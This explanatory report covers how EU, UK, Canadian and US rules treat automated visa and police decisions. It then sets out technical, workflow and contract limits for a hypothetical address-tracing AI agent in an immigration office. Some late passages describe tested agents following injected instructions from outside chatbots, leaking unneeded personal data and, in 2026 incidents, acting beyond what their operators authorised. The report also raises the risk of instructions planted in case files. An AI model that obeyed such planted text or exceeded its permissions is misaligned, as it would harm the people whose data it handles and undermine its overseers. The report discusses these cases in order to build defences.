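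The high-risk duties apply to a system introduced before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A system counts as introduced when the first unit of that model goes on sale or into use. If a company sells a risk-scoring tool to one police force in November 2027, another force could buy the identical tool in 2029 and use it without the high-risk duties until August 2030, six years after the Act entered into force. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the product.

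The EU's own large border databases have a separate timetable. Their AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act if they are put into service before 2 August 2027. This covers ETIAS, the travel permit system, which the Polish government reportedly expects to launch in spring 2027. Any AI in it would then have more than three years to comply, but it would lose that extra time if the launch slipped past the August cutoff.

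The bans don't wait for any of this, and neither does data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

### Decisions that no person really makes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A separate directive on police work bans solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects, unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

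In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for authorities to get round both rules by having someone sign the decision, which had seemed an easy way to do so.

#### SCHUFA and the bank

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that predict whether someone will repay. A bank refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculates scores but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

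If the agency was right, OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked and the agency, which did, didn't have to explain it. To close that gap, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

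Under this approach, a score that an office formally treats as advice can be the decision if it settled the outcome before anyone signed anything. It is still unclear how strongly an official must rely on the score, because the court gave no percentage. An office that accepts 95% of recommendations would look like OQ's bank, but that figure alone might not be enough. *SCHUFA* also concerned a private lender and the GDPR, so it didn't decide whether the same rule covers a risk score that custody officers nearly always follow. The reasoning could carry over, because the police directive uses similar words.

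A ranking is harder to challenge on this basis. Nodira's score put her in the higher-risk queue and determined how closely someone would look at her file, but applicants in that queue can still get visas. She would have to show that the queue largely decided the result, and an individual applicant can hardly do that without the office's figures.

#### Software that rewrites its own criteria

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the same court restricted which technology authorities may use. EU countries collect airline passengers' booking details and compare them with databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The court allowed this under strict conditions. One is that the criteria must be set in advance, so authorities may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

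The judges were concerned about false matches and unexplained results. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches. An officer must therefore review each match individually before anyone acts on it, and must give that review priority over the computer's result. The court added that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result effectively.

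The restriction doesn't cover every trained model. If a developer froze a model after training and experts approved its criteria, the model would no longer change them by itself, which could satisfy the court's first concern. It might still be too opaque for an officer to explain a particular match, which was the court's second concern.

#### Britain's looser rule

The UK inherited the GDPR and has since changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a person's signature isn't enough if they did nothing else meaningful. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling.

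But failing that test now has milder consequences than before. Public bodies and companies may now make many significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision, let them respond, offer human intervention and give them a way to contest the result. Tighter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnicity or biometric identifiers. Asylum claims contain a lot of such data because people often flee over their religion or politics. A visitor visa application may involve much less, although Nodira's file included a fingerprint search.

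Parallel rules for British police add an exception that lets them withhold those safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public security. If they do, a person must meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, which could be much too late for someone held in a cell.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's approach leaves no obvious advantage in adding a signature. Its federal directive covers systems that make or support a decision at any point in the process, including those where an officer decides at the end, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The question is how serious the effects are. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four levels:

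| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief and reversible | Software | No special approval |
| 2 | Short-term and probably reversible | Software | No special approval |
| 3 | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person | The department's top official |
| 4 | Irreversible and permanent | A person | The Treasury Board |

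Other duties increase with a system's level. A level 2 system needs a review by at least one outside expert or a peer-reviewed publication, and clients must be told in plain language that software will help make the decision. Staff must complete training courses for a level 3 system and repeat them for a level 4 system. The Secretariat drafted revisions in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so some details may have changed.

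To find the level, a department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Good answers about these measures can lower the risk score by 15%. A system with a score of 55% would then fall below 50% and move from level 3 to level 2, where the directive does not require a person to make the final decision. The measures might justify that change, but the department that wants to use the system also answers the questions. The main protection against it scoring the system too leniently is that it must publish the results.

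Canada's immigration department rated its visitor-visa triage at level 2. At that level the directive doesn't distinguish between approving and refusing, so it would let software refuse a visitor visa. The department's own policy prevents this, but a department can change its policy more easily than a government-wide rule. The rating also implies that the effects are short-lived and probably reversible. That seems right for most tourists, who can apply again. Nodira could apply again too, but she would miss her brother's wedding.

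The directive is an instruction to departments, with consequences for the officials who ignore it. It doesn't replace review by the courts.

### Agency duties and narrow rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the GDPR or the AI Act. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets extra duties for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them.

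"Principal basis" resembles the test in *SCHUFA*, because a recommendation can be the principal basis for a decision that an officer signs. In Europe a regulator or court can decide whether an official relied too heavily on a score, but under the memorandum the agency decides this about its own tools. Its chief AI officer, after consulting other officials, can also waive a duty in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app, the chief AI officer works for DHS, the department whose agents use the app.

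States and cities have written narrower rules, and some of them deal with a specific failure more precisely than the broad laws do.

**Face matches in Detroit.** When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or solely on a photo line-up that follows one. The line-up condition is the valuable one, because it would have protected Gatlin. The agreement binds only Detroit's police, and a court can enforce it for four years.

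Laws in California and Utah require police to disclose when AI helped write a report, and require the officer to confirm having reviewed it. Neither law limits what AI may draft. California also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, which lets a defence lawyer compare the two. If the officer signed the draft unchanged, the lawyer can ask about that in court, though it proves nothing by itself.

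A 2025 Virginia law requires a human decision-maker for pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole. Defendants can challenge an AI recommendation wherever the law would otherwise let them object. The law doesn't list arrests among these decisions. It also sets no standard for how carefully the person must consider the recommendation, so a judge who followed a risk score in every case would probably comply.

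### One refusal under four sets of rules

None of these laws sets a minimum time for reading an application. Suppose a model recommends refusing Nodira's visa, and an officer signs the refusal after two minutes. Her application has forty pages, so he had three seconds per page.

| Rules | Does his signature take the refusal outside them? | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Probably not, if he relied heavily on the model | A law that authorises the automated decision and protects her rights |
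| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | An overseer able to reject the recommendation, and notice to her that AI helped |
| UK | Only if his involvement was meaningful | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal |
| Canada | No | A published impact assessment and, at level 3 or 4, a final decision by a person |
| United States | Probably not, if the recommendation was a principal basis | Testing, monitoring and human oversight, unless the agency waives them |

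In the EU, the two minutes would be evidence of how the decision was made. If the office's records showed that officers almost always followed the model and rarely opened the documents, Nodira could argue under *SCHUFA* that the model had decided. If she succeeded, the office would need a law authorising automated refusals. The office could answer that this officer had read an accurate summary and recognised a straightforward refusal, but the contract on page 31 would make that hard to believe. The AI Act would add duties on the system's design and the officer's training. If the office had installed the model before December 2027 and not changed its design since, those duties might not apply until August 2030.

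A British caseworker who behaved the same way might also fail the test of meaningful involvement. The Home Office could still keep the automated step if it offered the safeguards, at least where the refusal didn't depend on sensitive data. Nodira would then have a right to have a person review the refusal, but the review would be useful only if that person read page 31.

A tool that recommends refusals would be new to Canada's immigration department, which would have to update its impact assessment. If the system were rated level 2 again, the result would be the strangest of all, because the directive wouldn't require an officer to decide and two minutes of attention would exceed the minimum. At level 3, an officer would have to make the final decision and be able to intervene at specific points. He could argue that his signature counted as making the final decision. The department would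 still have to explain the refusal to Nodira, and a court could overturn it if the explanation ignored an important document.

In the United States, a State Department consular officer would normally decide the application. The memorandum would require the department to test the model and oversee its use, but it might not help Nodira get this refusal reversed, and courts rarely review consular officers' visa decisions.

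#### When the case becomes a security matter

Her position would be weaker in most of these places if the recommendation came from a security check. The GDPR doesn't cover national security activities, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Because the AI Act exemption requires exclusive use, a visa office can't remove its ordinary screening model from the Act by also lending it to an intelligence service. But if the service runs its own model and sends the visa office only the words "security objection", the officer may be unable to find out how the model reached that result.

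The UK allows exemptions from data protection rights where national security requires them, and the American memorandum excludes national security systems. The April 2023 version of Canada's directive has no general exception for security or policing, though other laws or government orders can exclude an institution. The directive applies only to administrative decisions and lets departments withhold source code that processes secret data.

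Exceptions for police usually remove one protection each. An EU country can drop the requirement for a second person to review a face match, and European police can delay or limit what they tell a suspect about the use of AI. They also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Each exception has a plausible reason. For example, a suspect who learns of a search may destroy evidence. But with all three in place, police could arrest someone without a second review of the match and not tell them afterwards that AI was used, and the person would find no public entry for the system.

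## How agencies can limit a system in practice

The law leaves most of the details to the agency. It may require a person to oversee a system without specifying how many results that person should re-check, or how many mistakes should lead the agency to switch the system off. An agency can set limits in the software by withholding access to a database, in the workflow by requiring an officer to approve each result, and in the contract by forbidding the supplier to change the model without notice.

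A software limit can stop a search before it happens, while an officer can approve a result without reading it and a supplier's breach may be discovered only months later. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends fixed technical limits over written instructions. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should remove the agent's access to it, not just tell the agent not to use it.

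### An agent that traces addresses

Suppose 1,000 of an immigration office's letters come back each month because the recipient has moved. Staff need 30 minutes to trace each new address, or 500 hours a month. A correct address helps the recipient as well as the office, because someone who doesn't get a letter could miss an interview or an appeal deadline.

The office buys an AI agent that searches records and proposes an address. A caseworker approves the address before the office posts the letter again. The agent gives each proposal a confidence score. In tests on old cases with known addresses, 2% of the proposals above a certain cutoff were wrong, compared with 40% of those below it. In a typical month, 700 cases score above the cutoff and 300 below.

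| Limit | Setting | Error it addresses | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Reads only the office's own files, postal change-of-address records and the register of asylum accommodation | Relatives, housemates and unrelated private records drawn into the file | More cases for staff to trace, counted under "Confidence" |
| Forbidden actions | Never edits a record, contacts anyone, looks up a person who isn't on the list or starts another agent; stops after 75 people in a day | A wrong address taking effect by itself; mass searches | 12 hours, because staff enter the addresses |
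| Confidence | Proposes nothing below the tested score | Guesses | 150 hours to trace 300 people by hand |
| Approval | A caseworker sees the records behind each address and gives a reason for accepting or rejecting it | Two people with the same name | 47 hours, at four minutes each |
| Log | Records every search, result, score, approval and reason where the agent can't alter them | Mistakes and misuse that nobody can reconstruct | 8 hours to review |
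| Blind re-check | Staff who haven't seen the agent's answer trace 100 randomly chosen cases again | Wrong addresses that look right | 50 hours |
| Suspension | Five or more wrong addresses among those 100 | A decline after the data or model changes | None unless triggered |
| Expiry | Access to a person's records ends after seven days; the whole authorisation ends after six months unless a senior official renews it | Use that continues out of habit | 4 hours |

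The office still spends about 270 hours a month, 230 fewer than the original 500. It could save more by dropping some limits, but the confidence limit alone prevents about 120 wrong proposals a month, and each one prevented takes an hour and a quarter of staff time.

Managers are most likely to regret the limit on databases, because tax and health records would help them find more people. The Migration Policy Institute's *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations* cites an estimate that ICE could find the addresses of three out of four US adults in 2022. But people who fear that their tax or health records will reach immigration officers may stop paying tax or avoid the doctor. More data can also mean more errors. From 2002 to 2004, the Department of Homeland Security could not confirm a violation in 42% of the immigration-related hits from an FBI database that police use.

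If caseworkers catch half of the agent's 14 wrong proposals, seven letters a month go to the wrong address, and a stranger might open a letter about someone's asylum claim. Using the same addresses for dawn visits would be worse, because officers would wake the wrong household seven times a month. The office should therefore authorise the agent for letters only and test it again to a stricter standard before anyone uses it for enforcement.

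#### When five mistakes are too many

A sample of 100 can't measure the error rate precisely. If the agent's true rate stays at 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about one month in 20. If the rate rises to 10%, the office has a 98% chance of noticing in the first month. At 5%, that chance is 56%, so a moderate increase could go unnoticed for a month or two.

If the system is suspended, staff have to handle all 1,000 cases themselves, which takes 230 hours more than the office now plans for. Unless the office has people who can do that work, a manager will be tempted to raise the limit from five mistakes to ten.

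The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also advises departments to have experts occasionally do an agent's work by hand and compare the results. In address tracing, this comparison can miss errors because a person who searches the same three databases may find the same outdated address. The office should therefore also count how many of the new letters come back.

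#### Permission for one job at a time

IMDA's framework describes a similar expiry rule at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues an authorisation that lists which employee records the agent may use and caps the total payment. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. An immigration office could limit its agent's access in the same way, using each month's list of returned letters.

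Someone also needs to be responsible for each authorisation. The Government of Canada tells departments to pause, reassign or deactivate an official's AI agents when that official leaves, unless someone else explicitly takes responsibility for them. Otherwise, an agent could keep searching for years after the only person who understood its purpose has changed jobs.

### What governments ask of public bodies

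Singapore launched its framework at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

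Much of the framework consists of business examples, some of which apply well to agencies. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords on its own, diagnoses harder faults but needs an engineer's approval to fix them, and has no role in security changes. The address agent's work belongs in the middle group, which requires a person's approval.

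IMDA also recommends that an agent's request fail if the approval system breaks down or no supervisor can be reached. For example, if the caseworker is ill, the proposed address remains pending.

Canada's guide for federal bodies is stricter about approval. It calls for a person to confirm any action that sends, publishes, spends or updates something, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially easy to reverse. A posted letter can't be recalled, so a caseworker would have to approve each address. The Australian Government's guidance for agencies also calls for defined approval points, but its example of human oversight is a human on the loop. An office could cite that example to justify letting the agent post letters by itself while a supervisor watches a screen.

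The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) tells public bodies to ensure that people validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Central departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions, which the Home Office had not done for its asylum tools. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, covers agents that staff configure themselves in everyday office software. It says a manager should approve each agent in writing before anyone switches it on, and the organisation should list it in an inventory. It also suggests that an organisation might forbid agents to send automatic reports to email groups, because the user can't know who is in the group at any given time. That ban would be sensible for an agent that handles the addresses of asylum seekers, since some of them are hiding from violent relatives.

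Agencies in the United States had less guidance. NIST, the government's standards institute, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February to produce voluntary guidelines and support research on how AI agents prove their identity. Three months later, federal agencies still had no framework specifically for agents, according to FedScoop. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thinks the resulting standards may eventually influence what governments require when they buy software. The identity research could be useful to an immigration office, because if an AI agent and a caseworker share a login, nobody can tell from the log which of them ran a search.

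techUK, a technology trade association, reports in *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025) that every force there has agreed to have one named person answer for each AI system and to use each system only for its authorised purpose. The report recommends cautious, supervised pilots for AI agents.

### Whether the limits hold

Singapore's government and Google tested an agent that filled in social assistance applications in a web browser, partly to see whether it would leave out personal details that an application didn't need. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated them as relevant and sometimes because it treated everything it had as information to pass on. An address agent with access to a whole case file could likewise add a person's illness or religion to its proposal. An agency can prevent this by withholding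 the pages that contain such details.

In another of these tests, the agent had to talk to outside chatbots, and the testers gave one chatbot harmful instructions to include in its replies. The agent sometimes followed them and opened web addresses the attacker had chosen. Immigration files are also full of text written by outsiders. A document could contain an instruction to list everyone else at the address, and a model might follow it. Before going live, the office should plant such instructions in test files and try to make the agent open forbidden databases, to check whether its limits hold.

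A limit on the agent may also fail because of other software. The Government of Canada describes an agent that is only allowed to draft replies to the public, but works with a ticketing system in which certain reply or routing actions can automatically mark a case as closed. Some people then get incomplete service and staff have to reopen their cases, even though nobody intended the agent to close anything. In an immigration office, a new address in a file might automatically put that household on a list for enforcement visits. To find such effects, the office has to check what the next system does with each output.

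An agency should decide what access to give an AI agent by asking what would happen if the agent ignored every instruction. The Government of Canada similarly advises departments to assume that agents or their credentials may eventually be compromised. Todd Jacobs of the Theia Institute, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that even the companies that build agents can't guarantee that the agents will follow instructions. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their operators had not authorised.

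IMDA suggests a common rule that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it works for. For police databases, this rule allows too much access. A detective may be allowed to look up almost anyone, but in practice time limits how many searches the detective can make. An agent with the same login could look up a whole town overnight. It would be safer to put a separate program between the agent and the database. The program would answer one narrow question, such as whether a named person is wanted on a warrant, and stop after a fixed number of answers a day. The agent would never have its own login, but the police would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

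### What a contract can add

The UK Government warns that changes to the underlying system can alter how an agent behaves, so a supplier can weaken a tested agent without meaning to. The office's contract should therefore require notice of any new model, and the office should suspend the agent until it has repeated its tests. The contract should also give the office full logs of what the agent opened and let it suspend the service without a penalty. Payment terms can also reward speed over accuracy. ICE, for example, pays its tracing contractors a bonus for confirming locations quickly. A supplier paid for every address found would have the same reason to lower the confidence score.

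The law firm Bristows points out that the permissions in a contract should match how the system is configured. A contract might promise read-only access while the account the supplier created can also edit records. Reading the contract would not reveal this, but a technician could find it in minutes by checking the account.

AI developers have usage policies that can rule out some kinds of surveillance or automated decisions. Whether a policy binds a police force or immigration office depends on what the agency signed. A government may have negotiated different terms, and an agency that buys a finished product from another company may have no contract with the model's developer. Enforcement is also difficult if the model runs on government servers where the developer can't see how it is used. An agency should count a developer's policy as a safeguard only after confirming that its own contract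 includes the policy and working out who would notice a breach.

### Number-plate searches for immigration officers

Limits on access can fail even when the software works and every user has a valid password, because those users can run searches for another agency. American police use number-plate readers to find stolen cars and suspects. In 2025, the Migration Policy Institute relayed reports that state and local police had searched one privately run network of these readers more than 4,000 times since June 2024 on behalf of federal immigration authorities. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many searches led to an arrest.

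The immigration authorities did not need their own access to the network for these searches, because a local officer could search it for them. Limiting who may log in can't prevent that. The network would have to check why the officer was searching, and a typed reason is unreliable because the officer can enter a false one. Requiring a case number is better, because the software can check that the case exists and an auditor can later read what it was about.

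Legal limits have not always stopped data sharing either. Many states that issue driving licences regardless of immigration status restrict what they share with federal agencies, and Illinois requires a warrant, subpoena or court order. According to the Migration Policy Institute, such protections often lacked any means of enforcement, and information still routinely reached ICE. Mobile Fortify may spread the other way, from federal agents to local police.

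The address agent's limits would partly prevent this kind of growth. It searches only for people whose letters came back, so a police officer couldn't add a name to the list, and the six-month expiry would require a senior official to review how staff had used it. But once a caseworker approves an address and enters it in the file, the agent's limits no longer apply to it. An enforcement team that can read the file can send officers to the address the next morning. To prevent that, the office would have to restrict who can see the address in its main casework system, where the enforcement team may well have a stronger claim to access than the people who send the letters.
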